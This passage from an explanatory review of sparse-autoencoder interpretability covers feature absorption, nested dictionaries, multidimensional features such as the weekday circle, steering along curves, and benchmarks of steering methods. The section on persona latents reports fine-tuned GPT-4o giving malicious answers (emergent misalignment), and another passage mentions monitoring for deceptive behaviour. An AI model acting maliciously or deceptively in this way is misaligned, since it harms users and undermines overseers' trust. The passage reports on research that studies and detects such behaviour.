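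An SAE that is too narrow can also mix features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. Suppose a general feature is present in 40% of inputs, a specific feature accompanies it in a quarter of those, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the specific feature reduces the error to 0.07, so training will tilt it. They call this *hedging*. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging decreased with width but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest width they tested. Absorption increases with width, so changing the width to reduce one problem tends to make the other worse.

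### Nested dictionaries

If the loss causes these distortions, one remedy is to change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. Their main SAE had 65,536 latents and a loss built from five reconstruction errors:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

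The reconstruction x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ the first 6,144, and so on up to x̂₅, which uses them all. If the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent isn't, x̂₁ can't use the "short" latent, so a hole in the "starts with S" latent would increase the error in x̂₁.

The team saw the effect in a tiny model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on names and on female words such as "she" and "girl". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had specific latents for both names, but its general latent was still active on them.

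On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Its drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Most of its scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, while those of other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and similar problems come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits of SAEs.

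That is a good answer to the claim that wider dictionaries must be more distorted, but a weaker one to the charge of arbitrariness, because the researcher now has to choose the nested sizes as well, and these influence which concepts get a general latent. The inner dictionaries are also narrow, which makes them prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging against absorption by giving each inner level less weight than the next one out. A ratio of about 0.75 gave the best results on several measures, but results on another kept improving at higher ratios, and they showed that a single ratio can't always balance every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn the same features in another training run or at another sparsity. Researchers who use Matryoshka training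 therefore still have to choose the nested sizes and their weights, though judging by the absorption scores, a poor choice of these probably does less harm than a poor choice of width in an ordinary SAE.

### The shortest message

Another reply keeps the ordinary SAE and changes the rule for choosing its width. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine using an SAE to send activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, which adds little to the total when there are many activations. For each activation, the sender then has to say which latents are active and how strongly. Naming one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits, so if each value takes B bits, the message for one activation needs at most about

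L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

A wider dictionary usually allows a lower L0, but it takes more bits to identify each latent. The shortest message therefore tends to come from a dictionary of intermediate width. Minimising L0 alone would lead to one latent per activation.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation would take 5,376 bits, and a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would take about 2,006. (The paper prints 13,993 for the last figure, apparently because it multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The SAE has the shortest message, although the comparison favours it slightly because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods lose no information. The team also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. Among those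 with the same error, the SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, while wider ones had latents for nearly whole digits and narrower ones for small fragments.

The rule can also determine whether a combination of features should have its own latent. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. Adding a third latent for "A and B" always lowers L0, but it doesn't always shorten the message. If A and B are independent, the on-off pattern takes 0.94 bits per input with two latents and 0.95 with three, so two are better. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, two latents still take 0.94 bits but three take 0.69, so three are better.

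This is more principled than always preferring the sparser code. But the result depends on how often A and B occur together in the data, not on whether the network uses them separately. For the coloured shapes, with 7 bits per value, the formula gives 19.2 bits for the six separate latents and 10.2 for the nine combinations, so it favours the combinations, as the sparsity penalty did.

The rule also leaves some choices to the researcher, who has to decide beforehand how much error to tolerate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it can't select an L0 for a given width, because it only compares SAEs with nearly equal error. Which message is shortest also depends on which kinds of code are permitted, as Ayonrinde and colleagues show with "animal" and "bird". An ordinary SAE would tend to learn one latent for birds and another for all other animals. A code that first sends "animal", and only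 then specifies whether the animal is a bird, is always shorter, but that alone doesn't make it closer to the network.

### Choosing a dictionary, and whether "useful" is enough

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several widths to see which suits the task. One Gemma Scope SAE has one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues note that whether a single latent or a pair is more useful may depend on the context. Someone studying capitalisation would want the pair, but someone studying spelling might prefer a single latent. To choose L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking how much the decoder directions overlap and, if labelled data exist, also testing the SAEs on them. Comparing SAEs in these ways requires training many of them, and Bussmann and colleagues present their nested design partly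 as a way to get several levels of detail from one SAE.

One objection is that usefulness is too weak a standard. The goal of mechanistic interpretability is to find out how a network works, and a dictionary could misdescribe the network and still be useful for some task.

A defender of the task-based view can reply that tasks have right and wrong answers, and that latents often fail them. Latent 6510 looked convincing until a test with known answers showed that it missed cases. In the same study, no SAE matched the linear probes at identifying first letters, so SAEs can lose to a simpler method when judged by usefulness. The tests can also be causal. Bussmann and colleagues ablated the latents for one class of text and checked whether a classifier for that class lost accuracy while the classifiers for other classes kept theirs. The defender can add that "canonical" may be the stricter standard,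 but it helps little in choosing a dictionary today if nobody can tell whether a dictionary meets it.

This reply is weakest when nobody can write a test for the task. One attraction of SAEs is that they can find things nobody was looking for, such as the latent for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A researcher can't choose a dictionary by its performance on a task no one has thought of. Chanin and colleagues worry in particular about using latents to monitor for deceptive behaviour, where a latent's failure to fire would matter most in cases unlike any labelled example. The researcher would have to trust that a dictionary's good performance on known tasks will carry over to unknown ones. The most natural reason to trust this would be that the dictionary's latents match features the network uses, but this view is meant to avoid relying on that claim.

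## The view that the real units are subspaces or curves, not single directions

A third view is that a network does have its own units, and researchers can find them, but many are planes or curves rather than single directions. An SAE has to describe such a unit with several latents, and there may be many equally good ways to choose them. The latents would then differ between dictionaries even when the structure they describe is the same.

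### The weekday circle

The best-known example comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that maps each input on which it is active to a point in d-dimensional space. An ordinary feature has d = 1, since its value is a single number. But pairing the values of any two ordinary features would produce a two-dimensional one, so the definition needs a rule to exclude such pairs.

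Their rule is that a feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts are never active together. This would be true of dog breeds if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. Points spread around a circle are irreducible because the two coordinates constrain each other (if one is at its maximum, the other must be zero) but are usually both nonzero. In this sense a plane can be atomic, even though it can always be divided into two axes, because neither axis would be a feature in its own right.

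Real data rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close a feature comes to being reducible. To find candidates, they group an SAE's decoder directions by cosine similarity. They expect an SAE to cover a circle with many latents in similar directions, because using just two would often require both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They then reconstruct the activations from one group at a time and look at the resulting shape. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. In each, the values lay in order around a circle.

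A circle in a network's activations may have no effect on what the network does. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, so Engels and colleagues intervened on those two models. They found a plane in which the days formed a circle, moved the activation to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. When they tried positions across the plane in Mistral, the answer changed with the angle.

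They also tried the plane that SAE clustering had found at layer 8 of Mistral. At that layer, it was slightly less effective than a plane fitted directly to the task, shifting the gap between the scores of the original and target answers to −2.01 instead of −2.58. But it transferred much better to layer 6, where the gap was −2.32 with the SAE plane and 0.03 with the fitted one. So the SAE had learned a useful plane, even though no single latent represented it.

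### Why a ring of latents can turn

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and an SAE has seven latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The decoder directions are evenly spaced, about 51.4 degrees apart. The SAE projects each activation onto the nearest direction. If the angle between them is φ, the latent's value is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. Since φ is spread evenly between −25.7 and 25.7 degrees, the average squared error is 0.064.

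Rotating the whole ring of directions changes the error on particular activations but not the average error. The average value of the active latent doesn't change either, so a sparsity penalty would be the same at every angle. This means there are infinitely many equally good dictionaries, and two training runs may find different ones. But all of these dictionaries span the same plane, so the plane can be unique even when the directions in it are not.

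If the activations occupy only seven evenly spaced points on the circle, most of this freedom disappears:

| Ring turned by | Average error, full circle | Average error, seven points |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.064 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.064 | 0.030 |
| 25.7° | 0.064 | 0.188 |

The error for the seven points is zero only when the directions line up with them. Turning the ring by another 51.4 degrees also gives zero error, but this only reorders the latents.

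If two latents can be active at once, some of the freedom returns, because every point is an exact weighted sum of the two directions on either side of it, whatever the angle of the ring. A penalty on the summed activation would still favour the aligned ring for the seven points, because the activations sum to 1 when each point lies on a direction and to 1.11 when each is halfway between two. A TopK loss would be the same in both cases.

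This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which assumes that the strengths of active features vary freely. The coordinates of a point on a circle don't vary freely, because one determines the other up to its sign. For any real concept, the question is whether the activations fill the curve or sit at a few points along it.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends this to activations that combine several concepts. It treats an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few active *manifolds*, which are smooth curves or surfaces. An ordinary feature is the special case where the manifold is a ray. The important property for an SAE is the number of dimensions a manifold needs to fit in. A circle needs two and a helix needs three, even though a single number gives a position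 on either.

An SAE *captures* a manifold if one small group of latents, no larger than this number of dimensions, reconstructs every point on it. The alternative is *tiling*, where different latents cover different parts. Bhalla and colleagues call it *shattering* if the parts barely overlap, so that one latent takes over from another along the curve. They call it *dilution* if several redundant latents are active at each point and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold. Capture, shattering and dilution can all give a low reconstruction error.

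They also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose a manifold lies in k dimensions and the dictionary contains k directions that span exactly those dimensions. Suppose also that no two directions in the dictionary overlap by more than μ, the absolute value of their cosine similarity, where

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If the SAE reconstructs the manifold with little error, an ideal search for sparse codes will capture it with similarly little error. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so the directions must be at least 71 degrees apart.

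An ordinary SAE can't meet these conditions for a circle centred on zero. Its latents are never negative, so two directions cover only a wedge of the plane, and covering the whole circle takes at least three. Among any three directions in a plane, at least two must overlap by 0.5 or more. The theorem avoids this problem because its ideal search can use negative values, so it shows what a good dictionary would make possible, but not what an SAE's own encoder would do.

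To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations from 48 known manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each activation combined four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25. Capture was best with around four active latents, and with many more the SAEs moved into dilution. Even the best capture must have been incomplete, because each activation contained four manifolds and every type except the line segment needs at least two latents.

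They trained SAEs of five designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Adding latents to a group kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions each manifold needed. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds, spreading each one across more latents than it needs. Some of the excess may arise because latent activations can't be negative, but that alone would at most double the number of latents required.

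The years are a less convincing case of dilution. Many of the latents responded to a particular final digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues see these latents as pieces of one curve, but "ends in 7" and "the 1980s" are also sensible properties, and a network might well use them separately.

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many latents, someone has to put the group back together. Bhalla and colleagues do this by looking at which latents are active together. They record each latent i as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

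p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j tend to be active together after accounting for the others. Capture makes the J values in a group mostly positive because its latents are active together, while shattering makes them negative because the latents replace one another. In both cases the values are far from zero, which makes the group easier to detect than under dilution, where the signs are mixed.

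They compared the Ising model with other ways of grouping latents, using the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperatures. The Ising model and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly, unlike cosine similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used. The test covered only nine latents, which the researchers had chosen with the help of labels. Without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still describe such grouping as an unreliable workaround until there are methods that look for manifolds directly.

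### Steering along a curve

The weekday circle shows why steering with one fixed direction could go wrong. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and Thursday is at 154 degrees, and we steer from Monday by adding Thursday's direction. At strength 1, the activation is at an angle midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but less than half as far from the centre as any day. At strength 2, it is outside the circle at 133 degrees, and at strength 3, it is more than twice as far out as any day but still only at 143 degrees. Moving along the circle would instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday and stop at Thursday.

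Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along a curved path for several concepts. For temperature, they sorted activations into bins from cold to hot, averaged each bin, and moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This shows that moving along the path affects the output, but the experiment had no other path for comparison, so it can't show that the curve matters.

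Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the same model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then steered from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but tended to jump from the first day to the last along the straight line. Steering along the straight line also sometimes made words that weren't days more likely than any single day.

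They also measured how far the output probabilities differed from those of the unsteered model. For weekdays, the total difference was 0.34 when steering along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Months, letters and ages showed similar gaps, and on average the curve did 2.8 times better. They also took a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths lay closer to the fitted curve than straight lines did.

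This is good evidence that straight lines are the wrong paths between these averages. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they chose simple concepts with a known order, where the output is the concept itself, and looked only at the next token. Researchers have yet to test whether refusal or flattery, for example, has a comparable curve. Most also need labels to fit the curve, though *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes a way to learn it without them.

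Steering along a curve includes ordinary steering as a special case, as *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows. If γ(z) is the point at position z on the curve, moving by α adds

γ(z + α) − γ(z).

When the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, steering adds the same vector, αw, wherever the activation starts. Letting the vector depend on the starting point does not always help. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the best direction varied between clusters of activations, but a single fixed direction did better than the curved method on the corrigible-more dataset.

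### Unstable dictionaries and brittle steering

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds could explain two common complaints about SAEs: that different training runs learn different latents, and that steering with a single latent is often ineffective or brittle.

The turning ring shows that the first explanation can work. Bhalla and colleagues also found that SAEs of different designs had poorly matching decoder directions, but their codes aligned strongly on inputs from a single manifold. Some of that agreement is expected, because any two SAEs that reconstruct the same points well must preserve their arrangement. The comparison also mixes differences in design with differences in training, and absorption or a badly chosen L0 could make latents differ too. A more direct test would vary only the seed and check whether subspaces recur where latents do not. The first explanation also predicts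 that latents for concepts that fill a curve, such as colour, will differ more between runs than latents for concepts that sit at separate points.

There is less evidence for the second explanation. Neither set of steering experiments described above compares a curve with a single SAE latent. The straight lines in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments join two averages, so they end at the right place, which adding one decoder direction may not. But Engels and colleagues found that the answer depended on the angle, so overshooting the circle may do little harm. In that case, steering in the Monday example would fail at moderate strengths, when the activation is near the centre or points at a day in between. Single directions also steer some behaviours well, so the explanation needs to predict which ones.

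### How many concepts are like this

Engels and colleagues were surprised not to find more interpretable multidimensional features. They suggest that they may have failed to recognise some, that their clustering may be too weak, that most such features may have more than two dimensions, or that there may not be many. Bhalla and colleagues list more examples, but they chose most of the concepts for varying continuously. They also describe temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, and a straight line is an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

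Some of these lines are curved, however. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments on ages, the distance between two ages along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the distance between the corresponding outputs, compared with only 0.36 for straight-line distance.

The view allows some concepts to be single directions. Engels and colleagues' version of superposition includes features of one or more dimensions, so the Golden Gate Bridge could have a direction while the weekdays have a plane. This flexibility makes the view more plausible but also harder to refute. If researchers can freely choose the number of dimensions, they could describe almost any set of activations with a complicated enough surface. Wurgaft and colleagues hope that fitting manifolds to naturally occurring activations will help rule out such empty descriptions.

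### Seven days or a ring

Any seven points lie on some smooth curve, so finding a curve through the days of the week reveals little by itself. The order of the points is more informative. Seven points can form 360 different loops, and in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) confirmed that the shortest loop follows calendar order in the models they studied. However, they doubt that the arcs between the days mean anything.

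Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days, and these insensitive regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The smooth result at layer 28 may therefore reflect how directly late activations determine the output, rather than a continuous representation of the week.

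An arc between two days might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but clock times produced shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, compared with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between days. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

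The arcs don't seem to represent uncertainty either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. In web page excerpts, the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

These results fit seven states better than a continuous ring. However, some of the step-like pattern comes from the model's output scores for the names of the days, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark naturally occurring activations. Weekdays are also the kind of concept most likely to look discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave colour, which varies continuously, for future work.

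The days of the week lie in order around a circle in a shared plane, and Engels and colleagues showed that changing the position in that plane changes the model's answer. But this doesn't show that the model calculates "two days from Monday" by turning through an angle. The plane could just be where the network stores which day it is. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others in which a model represented cyclic concepts as circles without using the circles for the calculation.

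If the weekdays are seven points, those points fix the angle, so a dictionary with one latent per day is a better description than the turning ring suggests. Bhalla and colleagues found latents that each responded to a particular day. A list of such latents would leave out the order of the days, which is visible only when the latents are considered together. The choice between the plane and the seven latents as the right units then depends on whether later layers use that order or only the identity of the day.

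## The view that causal effects pick out features, and what steering has shown

On another view, a latent counts as a feature if intervening on it changes the network's behaviour in the way we would expect from its label. This test doesn't depend on whether another dictionary would contain the same latent.

The main argument for this view is that a network can contain a pattern without using it. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle but still gets most questions about them wrong. Intervening on a latent can show whether the network uses the pattern, while looking at the inputs that activate the latent can't. Also, when adding a latent's decoder direction produces what its label describes, that is independent evidence for the label and unlikely to be luck, because neither the usual labelling nor ordinary SAE training uses the latent's effects on the output.

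### What an intervention licenses

The philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known account of this kind of evidence in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while other relevant variables stay fixed. A barometer reading tends to fall before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one, so the reading doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, a latent could be active whenever a concept is present without affecting anything later in the network.

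A change to X counts as an intervention only if it fixes the value of X regardless of what normally determines it, is independent of the other causes of Y, and affects Y only through X. Steering easily meets the first two conditions, because the experimenter chooses the direction, the strength and the prompts.

Whether steering meets the last condition depends on what X is. If X is the activation's position along dᵢ, steering meets it, because nothing perpendicular to dᵢ changes at that layer. If X is the value of latent i, steering may not meet it. In the toy SAE, adding one unit of d₁ left latent 1 at zero and raised latent 3 from 4.5 to 5.1. If X is the concept in the label, the condition holds only if dᵢ carries nothing else that affects the output. A steering result therefore directly supports a claim about a direction, but a claim about a concept needs more evidence.

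On Woodward's account, causal claims also concern particular changes in particular circumstances. Setting X to 10 may change Y even if setting it to 1 does not, and the effect may disappear under different background conditions. He calls a relationship invariant to the extent that it continues to hold as the changes and circumstances vary.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The most famous steering result, from 2024, concerns latent 31164353 in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the Golden Gate Bridge is reliably present in the text when the latent is active, and that intervening on the latent produces relevant behaviour.

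To check the first, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (the text is unrelated to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Text that strongly activated the latent matched the label well. The latent also activated, more weakly, on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. It responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. According to Anthropic, it also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

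Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times the highest value it had reached in the training data, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic also reported that Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge when it turned the latent up.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the latent corresponds to the bridge when its activation is very high. But by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge. The essay compares naming the latent after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid".

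This narrows the causal result without undermining it. The experiment compared ordinary values of the latent with one far outside its normal range, so it shows little about what the latent contributes at its median value. Weak activations might have effects too small to matter, or they might contribute to something other than the bridge. Clamping the latent to values within its normal range would better test which is true.

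### Adding a direction and removing one

Adding a direction can show that it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating a latent can show that the model relied on it in the contexts tested. Neither result implies the other, as two made-up networks show. Each has latents A and B, which are normally 0 or 1. The first writes a certain word if A + B is at least 1, and the second writes it if A + B is at least 2.

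| Intervention | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to A where both are 0 | Word appears | No effect |
| Add 2 to A where both are 0 | Word appears | Word appears |
| Ablate A where both are 1 | No effect | Word disappears |

In the first network, A can produce the word, but ablating A has no effect when B is also there to produce it. In the second, the word always depends on A, but adding A at its normal strength isn't enough to produce it. Doubling A's strength produces the word in both networks, which hides this difference. A very strong clamp can therefore produce a behaviour that the latent never produces by itself on ordinary inputs.

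Experimenters often subtract a direction instead of ablating the latent, which can also mislead. Suppose in the first network A is 0 and B is 1, so the word appears because of B. Ablating A changes nothing, but subtracting 1 from A makes the sum 0, so the word disappears even though A did not cause it to appear.

There is also more than one way to ablate a latent. The formula given earlier replaces only the latent's value, while the clamping formula in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, by Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), replaces the activation's entire component along the decoder direction. Ablating latent 1 of the toy SAE at (3, 4) changed nothing by the earlier formula, but this one gives (0, 4). If ablating a latent by the earlier formula has no effect, the network may still be using the direction, a real possibility wherever absorption keeps the latent from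 firing.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI applied both kinds of steering to emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples per subject. They tested for misalignment with 44 prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

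To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o and narrowed these down by the following steps:

1. They compared each latent's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases.
2. They added each of these latents' decoder directions to every token in the original GPT-4o, at a fixed strength.
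3. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

All ten latents could make the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting their directions reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest was latent 10, named for having the tenth-largest increase in activation. It was most active in the pre-training data on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

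Other evidence supports this. The increase in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It was noticeable when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The latent is also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

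Together, these results are good evidence that the direction can produce the behaviour. The evidence that the fine-tuned models relied on it is weaker, because subtracting a direction can suppress behaviour that has another cause. Latent 10 was more active in those models, so it probably contributed. Returning it to its value in the original GPT-4o, and no lower, would show how much it contributed.

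Showing that a latent has a causal effect does not confirm its label. Wang and colleagues chose the ten latents for their effects and interpreted them afterwards. Seven of the labels concern toxicity, sarcasm, bad advice, scathing criticism or, less directly, conflict in fiction. The other three are "understatement", "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", and nobody would have predicted from these that adding the latent's direction makes a model malicious.

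The latents also had different effects. Latent 10 led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. No single latent produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any fine-tuned model, so "the misalignment feature" would be a poor name for any of the latents.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same two-way test for persona latents in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It keeps the 10% limit on incoherence but sets strengths separately for each model family, because their decoder directions differ in length and a strength of 5 in one model may not be comparable to 5 in another.

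Wang and colleagues qualify their success by noting that they already knew which behaviour to look for, could detect it easily, and were comparing models before and after a short period of training. Still, they report that they reached useful hypotheses faster with the SAE than with simpler methods.

### AxBench and the simple baselines

We can't tell how often steering works from a few striking latents. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a larger scale in *AxBench*, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. This should, if anything, have favoured the SAEs, because every concept came with a latent.

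For every concept, each method had to steer the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions, and scored the method on the other half. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

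If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat the word "bridge" a hundred times. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5.

They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score in the table is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
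|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most about one in six answers was passable on all three ratings.

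Prompting did best, but this is weak evidence about features, because developers had spent years making the models follow prompts, and a good prompt may work through many parts of the network at once. Difference in means is a fairer comparison for SAE latents, because it also adds a single direction. That direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. With 144 labelled examples per concept, difference in means did better than the SAE latents, so for many concepts the latent with the right label was probably not the best available direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering, and did better still.

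In the SAE rows, choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its published label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Linear probes were also excellent detectors but were worse than SAEs at steering. Whichever method is used, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best produces it.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the labels, which came from an automatic system that tends to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. A low score could therefore mean that the latent has no useful effect, or that it has a useful effect the label doesn't describe.

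### Selecting latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes. Latent 9508 at layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Steering with it has no effect at moderate strengths, and at high strengths it makes the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. Steering with latent 8827 at layer 22 makes the model write about hair, and the sentences are fluent at the right strength.

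Their *output score* needs only one run of the model per latent. They first multiply the decoder direction by the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into token scores, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most directly promotes. Then they steer with the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

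P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. It was near zero for most latents in the first half of the network and high for many in the last third. Few latents had both a high output score and a high input score, which measures how often the tokens that activate a latent are also tokens it promotes.

Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave much better results on AxBench with Gemma 2 9B:

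| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, selected by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as an improvement of two to three times, but the middle row shows that three-quarters of the gain at layer 31 appeared in the rerun, before any selection. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable language-model judge could explain the gain in the rerun. If so, fairly small differences on AxBench don't mean much. At layer 20, however, most of the gain came from selection.

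The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because selection removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, while LoRA and ReFT-r1 were scored on all 500. The result shows that some latents steer about as well as supervised methods, but it does not show that an SAE has a good steering latent for any given concept.

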